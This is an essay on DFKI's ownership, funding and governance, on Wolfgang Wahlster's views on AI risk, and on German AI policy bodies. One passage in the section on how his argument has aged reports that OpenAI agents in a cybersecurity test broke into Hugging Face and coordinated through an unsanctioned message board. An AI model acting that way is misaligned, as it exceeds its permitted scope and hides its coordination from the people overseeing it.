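# Wolfgang Wahlster, the DFKI public-private partnership and German AI policy

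## How DFKI is owned, paid for and governed

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz, or DFKI), founded in 1988, is a non-profit limited company that does AI research for public funders and industry. Its registered office is in Kaiserslautern, and it has other sites in Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt, laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck, and a branch office in Trier. Most of its owners are companies, including Google, Microsoft, SAP and Volkswagen, but most of its money comes from ministries. Its ownership and funding matter because its people have sat on many of the bodies that advise German governments on AI.

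Wolfgang Wahlster, born in Saarbrücken in 1953, is the scientist most closely tied to DFKI. He studied computer science and linguistics in Hamburg and earned his doctorate there in 1981 with a thesis on how a program that converses in ordinary language could explain its conclusions. He became a professor at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, helped to found DFKI, and was its chief executive from 1997 to 2019. He has since advised the management as Chief Executive Advisor.

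### A centre with a planned end

The idea for DFKI came from the research ministry. In the mid-1980s the research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, wanted "centres of excellence" on the American pattern, where firms and academics would work together and industry would pay part of the cost. AI was the first field in which he tried this. Jakob Tschandl describes these origins in a chapter about a rival of DFKI, the Gesellschaft für Mathematik und Datenverarbeitung (GMD), a federal computing research centre near Bonn. The chapter appears in the volume edited by Seising (2023), *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*.

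In August 1986 the ministry set out its terms to a group of AI researchers. Industry and the ministry would finance the centre jointly. The ministry would not dictate research topics, but it wanted to design the procedure for choosing them. After ten to fifteen years it would give up both financial and legal responsibility. Steffen Isensee, the official in charge, called this a "Sollbruchstelle", a predetermined breaking point. He argued that permanent institutes can outlive their subject, leaving the ministry to keep paying staff it cannot move to other work. Tschandl suspects that Isensee had the GMD in mind.

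The researchers liked the centre but not the terms, and they disagreed with the ministry mainly over fixed-term contracts. They also doubted that West Germany had enough qualified people to staff a centre of more than twenty scientists without depriving the universities of their teachers. They asked for more basic research and a gradual build-up.

DFKI opened in 1988 in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern, two university towns in different states. Tschandl mentions a political conflict over the location but does not go into it. Signs of it can be seen in the AI centres that Bavaria, North Rhine-Westphalia and the city of Ulm all acquired in these years. Both universities already had professors of AI, which must have helped, and a split site gave two state governments a stake in the result.

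The GMD was a founding shareholder of DFKI, which by 1990 had eleven shareholders, including Siemens and the software house ADV/Orga. Both companies had worked with the GMD on a ministry-funded project to build tools for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Thomas Christaller, who coordinated the project, credited it with bringing ADV/Orga into DFKI. IBM, Daimler-Benz and the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research, were also shareholders in the early years.

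In his preface, Seising calls Wahlster a co-founder of DFKI, together with Jörg Siekmann, a specialist in automated reasoning. Tschandl's pages on the founding describe the roles of Riesenhuber, Isensee and the researchers around Christaller, but don't mention Wahlster. Tschandl's history is written from the GMD's side and could easily have missed work done in Saarbrücken. Still, the ministry was already considering the main features of the design (joint ownership, industry money and a planned end) before there was any institute to direct. Gerhard Barth ran the company at first, and Wahlster's influence is clearest in the two decades of growth after 1997.

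The ministry continued to favour DFKI, which it had created. Bernd Reuse took over the responsible section in 1991. Christaller told Tschandl in an interview that Reuse wanted to gather all federally funded AI research in western Germany at DFKI, and that the ministry stopped approving applications from Christaller's own group. Christaller led the losing side, so his account needs some caution, but it fits what happened later. His expert-systems group dissolved around 1998, and Fraunhofer had absorbed the GMD by 2001. DFKI outlasted the GMD even though DFKI had a built-in breaking point and the GMD was a permanent institute. The ministry is still DFKI's largest single funder.

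### Shares and seats

DFKI is a GmbH, a German limited company, and its articles give it a charitable purpose. The local tax office has confirmed its non-profit status every year since 1990. According to its annual accounts for 2020, the *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2020 bis zum 31.12.2020*, DFKI's capital of 2.08 million euros consists of 40 shares with a face value of 52,000 euros each. At the end of that year, 33 shareholders held one share each, and DFKI kept the other seven to pass on to suitable companies. Four of the shareholders had joined during the year, including the chip maker Nvidia. The number of outside shareholders has hardly changed since. They held 33 shares in DFKI's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2023* and either 32 or 33 in its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*.

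For Volkswagen or Google, 52,000 euros is a small sum, and the share never pays a dividend. DFKI made a surplus of 4.7 million euros in 2020, and the management proposed to put almost all of it into reserves. A shareholder gets a seat on the supervisory board, which oversees the managing directors, and a close view of the research and the people doing it. Many shareholders also commission work. In 2020 DFKI was tuning machine-learning software for Google, designing a very small robotic vehicle for Volkswagen and teaching AI skills for Deutsche Telekom. DFKI says it charges its owners the same as other clients. It must make results from publicly funded projects available without discrimination, so on paper a share gives no privileged access to them.

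At the end of 2020 the supervisory board had 36 members, all unpaid. Companies had sent 28 of them, and Fraunhofer and the universities of Bremen, Kaiserslautern and Saarland had sent one each. The other four came from the federal research ministry and the states of Saarland, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, none of which owns a share in DFKI. A director of the regional power company VSE chaired the board, and an official of the Saarland state chancellery was deputy chair. By April 2023 a Deutsche Telekom manager was chair and another Saarland official was deputy, according to that month's edition of DFKI's *Company Profile*. The latest edition adds Lower Saxony and the Technical University of Darmstadt to the public side.

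### Where the money comes from

DFKI has no permanent yearly budget, as it confirmed in its entry in the Lobbyregister, the public register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and government (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). It has to win all of its money project by project. By contrast, a Max Planck institute, which does basic research, gets most of its money from a yearly grant from the federal and state governments. A Fraunhofer institute gets about a third of its budget that way and has to earn the rest.

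A research group applies for a grant, alone or with universities and firms. If the ministry approves, it covers part of the cost for a fixed period. DFKI pays for the work in advance, submits a statement of costs every quarter and then receives the grant money. It therefore needs ready cash, on average 16.4 million euros in 2020, and has to keep applying for new grants. DFKI worked on 463 projects and orders that year.

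DFKI reported a business volume of 64.6 million euros for 2020. Federal project grants made up 38.0 million of this, state grants 7.7 million and European Union projects 6.2 million, so about 80 per cent was public money. Funding purely from industry came to 8.9 million, or 13.8 per cent, down from 20.2 per cent in 2019, before the pandemic. The term "public-private partnership" needs some care because public money pays for most of the work, even though private shareholders own most of the company.

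DFKI has grown quickly. Its newsletters gave a budget of 44.1 million euros for 2016 (DFKI 2017) and 45.9 million for 2017 (DFKI 2018). For 2018, DFKI first reported a budget of about 49 million euros and 567 staff (DFKI 2019), then revised these figures to 48.8 million and 620 (DFKI 2019). The figure for 2021 is from DFKI's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021*.

| Year | Budget or business volume (million euros) | Staff | Student staff |
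|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 44.1 | 512 | 403 |
| 2017 | 45.9 | 539 | 415 |
| 2018 | 48.8 | 620 | 460 |
| 2019 | 57.5 | 645 | 470 |
| 2020 | 64.6 | 676 | 451 |
| 2021 | 76.4 | – | – |
| 2022 | 82.6 | 928 | 634 |

The figures for 2019 to 2021 are the portion of all orders that falls in each year, which may differ a little from the "budget" given for the other years, but the trend is clear. DFKI now has about 960 staff, 600 graduate students and more than 560 projects. In the Lobbyregister, it declared 24 public grants for 2024, totalling about 73 million euros. The research ministry gave 26.8 million, the economics ministry 13.6 million and the European Commission 9.8 million. Seven other federal ministries gave smaller sums. Six states paid a total of 13 million, mostly for research at their local DFKI sites, such as Darmstadt in Hesse and Lübeck in Schleswig-Holstein.

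Organisations that depend on federal grants may not pay their staff better than the federal government pays its own. In May 2017 the federal audit office criticised how the research ministry awarded grants, and in response the ministry froze new funding for DFKI. The economics ministry followed. They lifted the freeze provisionally in early 2018, on condition that DFKI prove by November that it complied with the pay rule. DFKI built a database comparing every employment contract with public-service pay, and had to ask the finance ministry for exemptions for its two managing directors. A year later the management still listed the pay rule as a handicap in hiring. There is no record of a shareholder using similar leverage over DFKI.

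According to the same 2021 accounts, an internal review of how DFKI had used its grants found suspected breaches of the law by a senior employee in earlier years. DFKI considered a substantial repayment unlikely and set no money aside for one, which its auditors accepted.

A separate Scientific Advisory Board, made up of professors from outside DFKI, meets twice a year to examine the progress and results of the publicly funded projects. Frank van Harmelen of the Free University of Amsterdam and Milica Gašić of Düsseldorf joined it in 2020.

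DFKI transfers its results partly through prototypes and patents, and to a large extent through staff who leave. It calls this second route "technology transfer via heads". Employees spend some years gaining qualifications at DFKI, then move to a firm, take a university chair or start their own company. By April 2023 DFKI counted 103 spin-off companies with more than 2,500 jobs. More than 160 former staff have become professors. The fixed-term contracts that the researchers fought in 1986 contribute to this transfer, because staff who cannot stay take their knowledge elsewhere.

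### Verbmobil

The Verbmobil project, which ran from 1993 to 2000 under Wahlster's scientific leadership, established his reputation and DFKI's. It aimed to build a system that could translate spontaneous speech, including hesitations and unfinished sentences, between German and English and between German and Japanese. The research ministry paid 116 million marks (about 60 million euros), and industrial partners including Siemens, Philips and DaimlerChrysler added 52 million marks. A large group of universities did much of the research.

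The project ended with a working prototype that could interpret conversations about appointments and travel plans. It left behind trained people, new firms and large annotated collections of spoken language that other researchers could use, but it did not lead to a mass-market interpreter. In 2001 Wahlster received the Deutscher Zukunftspreis, the German president's prize for technology, for his work on language-understanding computers. Industry paid 31 per cent of the project's cost, well above the 14 per cent that it contributed to DFKI's income in 2020. Even so, the state took most of the risk, and the project built DFKI's reputation.

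### Who might steer whom

DFKI's shareholders include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and much of the German car industry. These owners could push the research towards their own products, or influence the advice that DFKI's scientists give to governments. At least one partner organisation takes the influence on research for granted. RICAIP, a Czech-German centre for industrial research, writes in its profile *DFKI*, presumably as praise, that the presence of the big companies among the shareholders "determines the focus of its research and innovation activities".

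DFKI's structure protects it against capture by any one firm. No outside shareholder holds more than one share in forty, and direct competitors sit alongside each other, ministries and universities. Gifts are also small. In 2024 Intel gave a little under 300,000 euros and Google about 250,000, both for basic research, together less than one per cent of what public bodies granted that year. A minister can redirect DFKI with a funding call, while Google would have to persuade some thirty other owners.

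The protection is weaker against interests that the owners share. BMW, Volkswagen, Daimler, Bosch and ZF compete with one another, but all of them would probably like public money for industrial AI and light rules for its use. Outside review does not help much either, because the Scientific Advisory Board examines publicly funded projects, not whether a DFKI professor's advice to a minister favours industry. The accounts contain no sign that a shareholder has distorted a research result or a piece of advice, but they would be unlikely to show it if one had.

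DFKI has a second conflict of interest, which looks larger on the figures, because it depends on funding from public AI programmes and also helps to write them. DFKI reported in its 2020 accounts that it tries to take an active part in shaping funding programmes and that many of its experts advise politicians, including on German and European funding law. In the Lobbyregister it names seven people, including Wahlster, who represent its interests to parliament and government. The declared effort is tiny (between 10,000 and 20,000 euros in 2024, and a tenth of one full-time post), and DFKI states that it is not currently lobbying on any particular law. But because it earns four fifths of its income from the state, it has good reason to describe AI as something the state should fund, whatever its shareholders think. That description may still be right, but when DFKI and a ministry agree about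 AI, either could have influenced the other.

DFKI's central promise, to carry research into use, has critics. In 2025 the German AI association (KI Bundesverband) complained that research and application in Germany are still isolated from each other. The association represents companies that sell AI, many of them young, which would gain if public money moved from institutes to firms. But the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which had less at stake, made a similar criticism in 1994 when it evaluated the research ministry's first ten years of AI funding. According to Tschandl, it rated the building of research infrastructure above average and the transfer into use below average, and found the commercial results unsatisfactory. The evaluation covered the whole programme, and DFKI was then only six years old. DFKI's 103 spin-offs are a partial answer to the criticism, but they are small, with about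 2,500 jobs in total, or about 24 each on average.

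## What Wahlster has said about the risks and uses of AI

Wahlster gave his fullest known account of the dangers of AI in a 2015 interview with the German computer trade paper Computerwoche. Prominent entrepreneurs and scientists were warning about AI at the time, and the interviewer, Jan-Bernd Meyer, first asked whether such systems endanger people. Wahlster, who was still running DFKI, replied that more than thirty years in the field had only increased his respect for human intelligence. He said the claim that AI could become independent and threaten humanity was science fiction.

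### The argument of 2015

Meyer asked why this could not happen. Wahlster answered that machine learning is fundamentally different from human learning. He said machines were already better than people at finding patterns in very large amounts of data, but could acquire only very limited common sense, because common sense also draws on social and emotional intelligence. The software behind route planners and voice assistants was extremely complex, but he saw no sign that it might give rise to a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at practically every intellectual task.

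Wahlster said machines had not even reached the level of a preschool child in everyday intelligence. The best backgammon programs could beat the best players, but no AI system could teach a child to ride a bicycle. AI had little chance of solving problems that were vague or uncertain, or where emotions mattered.

Wahlster also argued that AI researchers wanted to assist people where that made sense, not copy them with all their weaknesses. In the car factory of the future, he said, a lightweight robot would take over work above head height and hand the worker the right part at the right moment. It would need AI to recognise what the worker was about to do, because the worker should set the pace.

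When Meyer pointed out that companies were doing research in this direction, Wahlster talked about hype. He said internet firms were investing heavily, and popular authors with no standing among AI researchers were raising expectations that the technology could not meet. This had happened before with neural networks and later with expert systems, and he saw another bubble forming around machine learning. In the United States, such disappointments had led to "AI winters", when funders cut research budgets drastically. He thought Germany had escaped them by sticking to serious basic research and useful applications. DFKI depends on project grants, so its chief executive had a practical reason to dislike grand claims about AI, whether hopeful or frightening, though he may still have been right about them.

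The only opponent named in the interview was Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts superintelligence and human immortality. Wahlster said that well-known American computer scientists had distanced themselves from these ideas. But Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligence, and Wahlster did not address the argument of researchers who fear it. These researchers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could do great damage and resist correction, even if its mind were nothing like a human one.

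### The risks he accepted

Wahlster said that people's fears were a serious matter and that researchers should discuss the risks of self-learning systems openly. He worried about unreliable AI in critical equipment, and particularly about cyberattacks on that equipment, because software this complex can behave abnormally without anyone noticing at once. Large programs almost always contain errors, he said, so nobody should rely on them completely. He also saw criminal misuse, for instance by terrorists or in the financial underworld, as a permanent risk.

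Wahlster recommended formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, to guard against programming errors, but only for small safety-critical modules. Nobody can write an exact specification for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, so verification can protect the parts around a learned model more easily than the model itself.

His main remedy was explanation, the subject of his 1981 doctoral thesis. He said a system that learns from data should be able to make its proposals at least plausible to the person responsible and answer that person's critical questions in real time. He gave the example of a nuclear control room where such a system recommends an emergency shutdown and tells the operator to insert the control rods. The operator must be able to ask why. Wahlster said an operator who does not understand the explanation at all should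 not carry out the proposal.

A reactor is an odd example for his rule, because refusing what one does not understand is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Reactors have protection systems that shut them down automatically when certain readings pass a limit, without waiting for an operator to agree. Missing a necessary shutdown could be a disaster, which is worse than losing money on a needless one.

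The rule works better in his medical example, in which IBM's Watson system advises a doctor to perform a dangerous operation. Wahlster said Watson should give its reasons as a colleague would, not just report that it has evaluated ten million data points. The doctor is liable for the treatment, just as a doctor would be for a wrong dose caused by a misprint in a textbook.

The remedy has two other weak points. Wahlster admitted that nobody can follow in detail how a complex learning method works through terabytes of data, so a plausible explanation may not be the true one. He also wanted human pilots to be able to switch off a clearly malfunctioning autopilot, but he had just warned that malfunctions in AI systems may not be obvious.

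### Mainz and the risk pyramid

Two years later, Wahlster (2017) was blunter. In *Ansprache des Stiftungsprofessors 2017 beim Fundraising Dinner*, a speech accepting an endowed professorship in Mainz, he said he had no time for "singularity prophets". The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself too quickly for people to keep up. He thought these prophets were stirring up the fear that superintelligent robots would subjugate humanity, a theme he associated with trivial science fiction. He said the main danger, as with any advanced technology, was that organised crime, terrorists and totalitarian states would use AI. He did not repeat his earlier warnings about faulty or vulnerable systems.

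Most of the speech was about the uses of AI. Wahlster said it would secure German prosperity by being built into the country's export goods, from combine harvesters to dishwashers. It would also help robots work in contaminated buildings and the deep sea. He acknowledged that it would automate jobs too, including some of the work of radiologists, lawyers, bank staff and programmers.

He wanted early public debate, including in citizens' forums, to avoid "the feeling of a loss of control" and the resistance to AI that might follow. He used almost the same words in *Künstliche Intelligenz für den Menschen* (2018), the outline of his Mainz lectures. In both texts, he describes loss of control as something the public might feel, without considering whether it could really happen.

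Wahlster had more to say about regulation in *Was kann KI, was soll KI, was darf KI?*, a joint interview that he and Tanja Rückert, a manager at Bosch, gave some time after the spring of 2020. Both sat on the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme, the expert network on AI that the federal research minister co-chairs.

Wahlster described a pyramid of risks, with uses that the law should forbid at the top and harmless products at the bottom. One use he would forbid is stimulating someone's brain, except in medical treatment, to make them act involuntarily. He also called autonomous weapons that select their own victims unethical. He thought the state should leave harmless products alone if possible, so as not to hinder innovation, and said it made no sense to certify every chatbot that recommends recipes. Risky products needed certificates, he said, and he thought industry wanted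 them too, partly as protection against liability and partly because whoever sets the standards later dominates the market.

A pyramid of this kind sorts AI by what people use it for, which was reasonable when most systems did one job. It works less well for a general language model, which has no single place in the pyramid because it can both recommend a recipe and help someone write malicious software. The EU's AI Act, which also sorts uses by risk, has separate rules for general-purpose models.

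### Since 2023

The 2017 speech remains Wahlster's latest known statement on superintelligence. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Some German researchers took a public position, including Holger Hoos, a Humboldt professor, who signed the letter. He said in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* that a pause would give people time to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation they needed. Wahlster is not known to have commented on the letter or on the final AI Act.

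London Speaker Bureau's *Interview with Wolfgang Wahlster* (2023) announced a conversation about jobs, regulation and the limits he would personally set for AI, but included none of his answers. In *AI Grid as a talent factory and career springboard*, Wahlster (2024) wrote about a network for young researchers that he had started with money from the research ministry. He argued that Germany played "in the Champions League" of AI, that it led in industrial AI, and that the press was often wrong to present China and the United States as the absolute leaders. He didn't discuss risk, which is unsurprising in a text about careers.

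In October 2026, Plattform Lernende Systeme released a video in which Wahlster surveys German AI research. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft (2026), a German science news service, announced it as an overview of the field's history, strengths and future, and did not mention danger or superintelligence.

The interview is good evidence that, while he was running DFKI, Wahlster thought uncontrolled AI was science fiction. It is unclear whether he still thinks so. Many researchers have changed their minds since 2015, and he may be one of them.

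### How the argument has aged

Most of what Wahlster said in 2015 about the limits of AI is out of date. Language models now interpret vague requests, write software and hold conversations on almost any subject. A chatbot can give a parent a sensible plan for teaching a child to ride a bicycle, although it cannot hold the bicycle steady. Andreas Dengel, managing director of DFKI in Kaiserslautern, is sceptical about the singularity, but he wrote in a 2026 opinion piece, *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, that AI is already more intelligent than people in many respects, or soon will be, depending on the perspective.

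Wahlster's 2017 speech contained a related prediction that has not held up well either. He said that AI based purely on machine learning soon reaches its limits, because statistical learning from observations can hardly capture the knowledge that humanity has built up over thousands of years. He saw no sense in having a computer rediscover Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, through its own experiments. He expected progress from hybrid systems, which combine learning with knowledge that people supply. But people have written down most of their knowledge, and language models learn a great deal of it, including Maxwell's equations, statistically from text. Hybrid methods are still used, for example when a model uses a calculator or a proof checker. He was right about programmers, at a time when he felt he had to assure his audience that they had heard him correctly.

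Wahlster's claim that machines and people learn differently is probably still true, since a child learns to speak from far less language than a model needs. But this difference does not make machines safe, and a system that learns in unfamiliar ways may also fail in unfamiliar ways. Researchers at DFKI wanted to build assistants, but that is little reassurance because companies elsewhere were free to aim for superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluator METR reported in August that they had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. The incident did not threaten humanity, but it makes the first half of his claim, that AI cannot become independent, hard to defend.

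His demand for explanations and a responsible human has held up much better, because it never depended on AI being weak, but it has proved difficult to meet. *Erklärbare KI* (Wenke 2026), a conversation with Rolf Drechsler, who leads a research department at DFKI, describes the decisions of neural networks as barely traceable. Drechsler warns that generative models also invent plausible facts, such as scientific references that do not exist. Such a model could presumably invent a reason too, so the operator in Wahlster's control room could not simply trust its explanation. The number of decisions is another problem, because a person who can question one proposed shutdown can hardly question every step that a large team of software agents takes in a day.

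### Other voices at DFKI

DFKI's senior researchers agree that AI should assist people and leave them in charge, but they disagree about how worried to be. The views of Antonio Krüger, who now heads the institute, seem closest to those Wahlster expressed in 2020. According to Saarland University (2025), Krüger told the broadcaster BR24 that AI could create a lot of economic value, including in Europe. In Visser's undated interview, *Antonio Krüger*, he says that regulation must not stifle innovation, though he also thinks the EU's rules could make Europe a pioneer.

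Dengel was replying to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said "we are now in the singularity". Like Wahlster in 2015, Dengel suspects hype, and he notes that Altman was preparing to take OpenAI public. But he calls the singularity "a long-term possibility" rather than "science fiction". He argues that AI still lacks continuous learning and causal thinking, and that AI that independently builds ever stronger AI is a long way off. His last claim looks the weakest, since he also says that AI is already writing software and supporting research.

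Dengel comes closer to Russell's concern when he discusses goals. He writes that an agent built for efficiency can make excellent local decisions and still push society in a harmful direction. He wants people or democratic institutions to make the actual decisions, and he supports the AI Act.

Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, goes further. In Müller's *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, an interview at the 2026 IJCAI conference in Bremen, he says that AI agents clearly make harmful activity such as cyberattacks easier, though he adds that he is not a security expert. He says researchers need more time to build safeguards before highly autonomous systems come into wide use, and that good regulation can give them that time. He cites Russell in support. In the 2020 interview, Wahlster's main worry about regulation was that there might be too much of it.

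Sonntag still shares Wahlster's ideal of AI as an assistant. He defends what he calls "weak AI", systems with limited responsibilities, such as one that looks for malignant tissue in a medical image while experts check the results. In 2015 Wahlster gave the modest aims of AI research as a reason not to worry. Sonntag thinks society has to insist on those limits because companies are already deploying systems that go beyond them.

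Hans Uszkoreit, a computational linguist long associated with DFKI, discussed the same dangers on ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026), a talk-show episode about AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026), in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, describes a conversation with him about both progress and risks. A talk-show guest speaks for himself, so the programme is weak evidence of any position at DFKI.

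## Where Wahlster and DFKI took part in policy-making

Wahlster's clearest contribution to German policy is the name of a programme for factories, Industrie 4.0. He helped devise it as a government adviser and argued for it publicly with a senior official of the research ministry. He and other DFKI researchers later sat on bodies that dealt with AI itself, but it is harder to trace those bodies' decisions to their advice.

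### Industrie 4.0

From 2006 to 2013 Wahlster belonged to the Industry-Science Research Alliance, a council that advised the federal government on its High-Tech Strategy. He handled information technology there with Johannes Helbig of Deutsche Post and Henning Kagermann, a former head of SAP and by then president of acatech, the national academy of engineering. In DFKI's *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), an interview with the institute's own spokesman, Wahlster said that the research minister, Annette Schavan, had asked the council for ambitious projects that would put German research to use in major industries. By his account, the three advisers settled on cyber-physical systems, which are networked objects with built-in software and sensors, in September 2010.

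An acatech study had identified many uses for cyber-physical systems. Wahlster, Kagermann and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the research ministry chose manufacturing, on which, by Wahlster's estimate, half of German jobs depended directly or indirectly. In December 2010 the three met at acatech in Berlin and agreed that the name "cyber-physical production systems" was too clumsy. Wahlster suggested "Industrie 4.0", which sounded like a new software version.

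The advisers proposed the project to the government on 25 January 2011. On 1 April Kagermann, Lukas and Wahlster presented it in an article for VDI nachrichten (2011), a weekly paper for engineers. They wrote that machines, electrically powered mass production and electronics had brought three industrial revolutions, and that the internet was now bringing a fourth. In the factory they described, the unfinished product would carry a digital memory with processing instructions for each machine, and no central controller would be needed. They wanted Germany to be the leading supplier of this technology by 2020. Two days later Wahlster used the term "Industrie 4.0" at the opening of the Hannover trade fair, and by his account Chancellor Angela Merkel repeated it in her own speech.

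Lukas, who ran the ministry's department for key technologies, wrote the article with two co-authors. It ended by reporting that the project had already been adopted and that work on it had begun. However, *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, 2013) dates the government's adoption to November 2011, seven months later. The article may have meant the advisory council's decision in January. In any case, a senior official was publicly treating the project as settled well before it entered the government's action plan.

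A working group spent most of 2012 on the details. Kagermann and Siegfried Dais of Bosch chaired it, and Wahlster led one of its five subgroups, on people and work. Company managers led the other four. Lukas and four other ministry officials attended as guests. The group's requests included common technical standards, better broadband, secure systems, training and changes to the law. The title page of its final report credits Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, but a core team of about a dozen people from companies, associations, acatech, a university and a trade union also wrote it. No one on the core team came from DFKI, though acatech's *Industrie 4.0* lists two DFKI researchers among the further authors.

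Kagermann presented the report to Merkel on 8 April 2013. The next day three industry associations, including Bitkom, which represents digital companies, founded Plattform Industrie 4.0 to continue the work. Industry ran its steering committee, and acatech coordinated its scientific advisers. The platform's implementation plan of April 2015, *Umsetzungsstrategie Industrie 4.0*, carried a note that it reflected the views of the platform's associations and companies. The research and economics ministries took over leadership of the platform that year. Their funding is usually quoted as up to 200 million euros, which was a ceiling and does not show what they spent.

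Lukas, a ministry official, helped to choose the subject and signed the article, whereas officials normally just receive a report and decide what to do with it. The advisers can hardly have needed to persuade his department, which had also been funding the underlying research. Since 2008 Wahlster had led SemProm, a ministry-funded project on digital product memories, and the 2011 article pointed to work on such memories as a foundation for the new programme. DFKI had been developing a demonstration factory in Kaiserslautern since 2005. The advisers were therefore recommending a much larger version of something the ministry already supported. They knew the field well, which is a good reason to consult them, but neither they nor Lukas had much incentive to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

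It is also unclear who influenced whom. Schavan's request came first, and Lukas may have wanted respected outsiders to support a project he already favoured. Germany would probably have funded networked factories in some form anyway. As Kagermann and colleagues noted, the European Union had put 1.2 billion euros into a partnership called Factories of the Future, and China was investing heavily in the internet of things. The decision to concentrate on manufacturing and the name look more like the three men's work. The evidence about the name comes mainly from Wahlster, who gave his account to his own institute ten years later, although Kagermann and Lukas were both well placed to contradict him. Kagermann also gets credit for Industrie 4.0, and received the Honda Prize for it in 2020.

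### The AI strategy of 2018

In July 2018 the federal government agreed on key points for a national AI strategy (Bundesregierung 2018). It drew on a 2017 report by an expert forum on autonomous systems, a hearing that Merkel held with experts in May 2018 and preparatory work in the ministries. It then held six specialist forums and an online consultation that drew 109 comments, according to de.digital's *Federal Government adopts Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018). *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, which Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) published for a think tank in May 2018, had already outlined such a strategy.

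In the July chapter on research, the government promised more centres for machine learning but did not mention DFKI. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), published in November, had a paragraph on DFKI. In it, the government described DFKI as the world's largest AI research institute, praised its more than 70 spin-offs and gave it "a special role" among the centres that were to put research into practice. The government also wanted to modernise DFKI's structure and promised to start talks with the shareholders without delay. Someone may have pressed DFKI's case in those four months, or an official may have noticed that the largest institute was missing.

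The government also promised the AI centres internationally competitive pay, within the scope of the Academic Freedom Act, which relaxes pay and budget rules for certain research organisations. DFKI must have welcomed this, as it had just been through a funding freeze over its salaries. But its management continued to list the pay rule as a handicap, and DFKI still has no permanent budget, so the promised reforms changed little about how it operates.

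The research, economics and labour ministries jointly wrote the strategy and announced about 3 billion euros for the years to 2025. They expected business, science and the states to at least double this. Bitkom (2018) calculated that the 3 billion came to 500 million euros a year and called that far too little. The economic stimulus package of 2020 raised the total to 5 billion. The cabinet confirmed the increase when it updated the strategy on 2 December 2020, according to the preamble to a later parliamentary question from the Christian Democrats, which the Bundesregierung answered.

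Much of the money was slow to arrive. The KI Bundesverband (2023) complained that the government had spent only 1.28 billion euros on the strategy by May 2023, about a quarter of the promised total, though more than half of the period had passed. In another parliamentary answer, the Bundesregierung put its AI investment in the 2022 and 2023 budget years alone at 1.54 billion euros, but it could clearly assign only 730 million of this to the categories the questioners had asked about, such as research, infrastructure and professorships. The two were probably counting different things. As a lobby for AI companies, the association also had a reason to choose the lower figure.

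The strategy probably contributed to DFKI's rapid growth in these years, but DFKI had been growing before it and also had other funders.

### Plattform Lernende Systeme

The research ministry started Plattform Lernende Systeme in 2017. In *Industry 4.0 and It's Impact on Tomorrow's Working Life*, a talk on behalf of acatech, Stark (2019) placed it last in a series of government projects that began with Industrie 4.0 and continued with digital services and autonomous systems. Many of the same people were involved. Wahlster joined the steering committee, and acatech, which had coordinated the Industrie 4.0 working group, runs the office.

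Plattform Lernende Systeme has nearly 200 members from research, business and wider society, who write papers in working groups on what AI could do and how people should use it. In its 2018 strategy, the government made the platform an advisory body on AI research cooperation and asked it for practical recommendations. The platform calls itself an independent broker in *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, its progress report for 2024 and 2025. That seems to overstate its independence, because a minister co-chairs the platform and the research ministry therefore helps run a body that advises the ministry.

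Wahlster had regular contact with the minister through the steering committee. How he used that contact is much harder to determine, because the platform publishes its papers in the name of whole working groups.

### Parliament's inquiry commission

The Bundestag, the federal parliament, had its own inquiry commission on AI from September 2018 until autumn 2020. Its 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts held 94 meetings, including project group meetings, according to INPUT Consulting (2020). Each party chose its own experts, and the Social Democrats introduced theirs in *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2018).

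Two of the 19 experts came from DFKI, though Wahlster was not a member. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, among the members for the governing Christian Democrats. He worked on health and on jobs, education and research. Aljoscha Burchardt, a specialist in language technology, sat for the opposition Free Democrats. KI-Campus' *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt* confirms his role. He worked on the economy and the media.

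The commission advised parliament and could not bind the government. The largest change in AI policy that year was the increase in funding from 3 to 5 billion euros. The governing parties had agreed on it in the stimulus package before the summer, so the commission's final report, which came later, could not have caused it.

### Standards and certificates

In the 2018 strategy, the government also announced a roadmap for AI standards. Standards are usually voluntary, but laws and contracts often refer to them, so the people who write them can influence which products reach the market. DIN, the German standards institute, and the economics ministry founded a steering group on 1 August 2019 and made Wahlster its head. DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019) lists him among the 18 members as a representative of Plattform Lernende Systeme and Jana Koehler as a representative of DFKI,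 so in practice DFKI had two people in the group.

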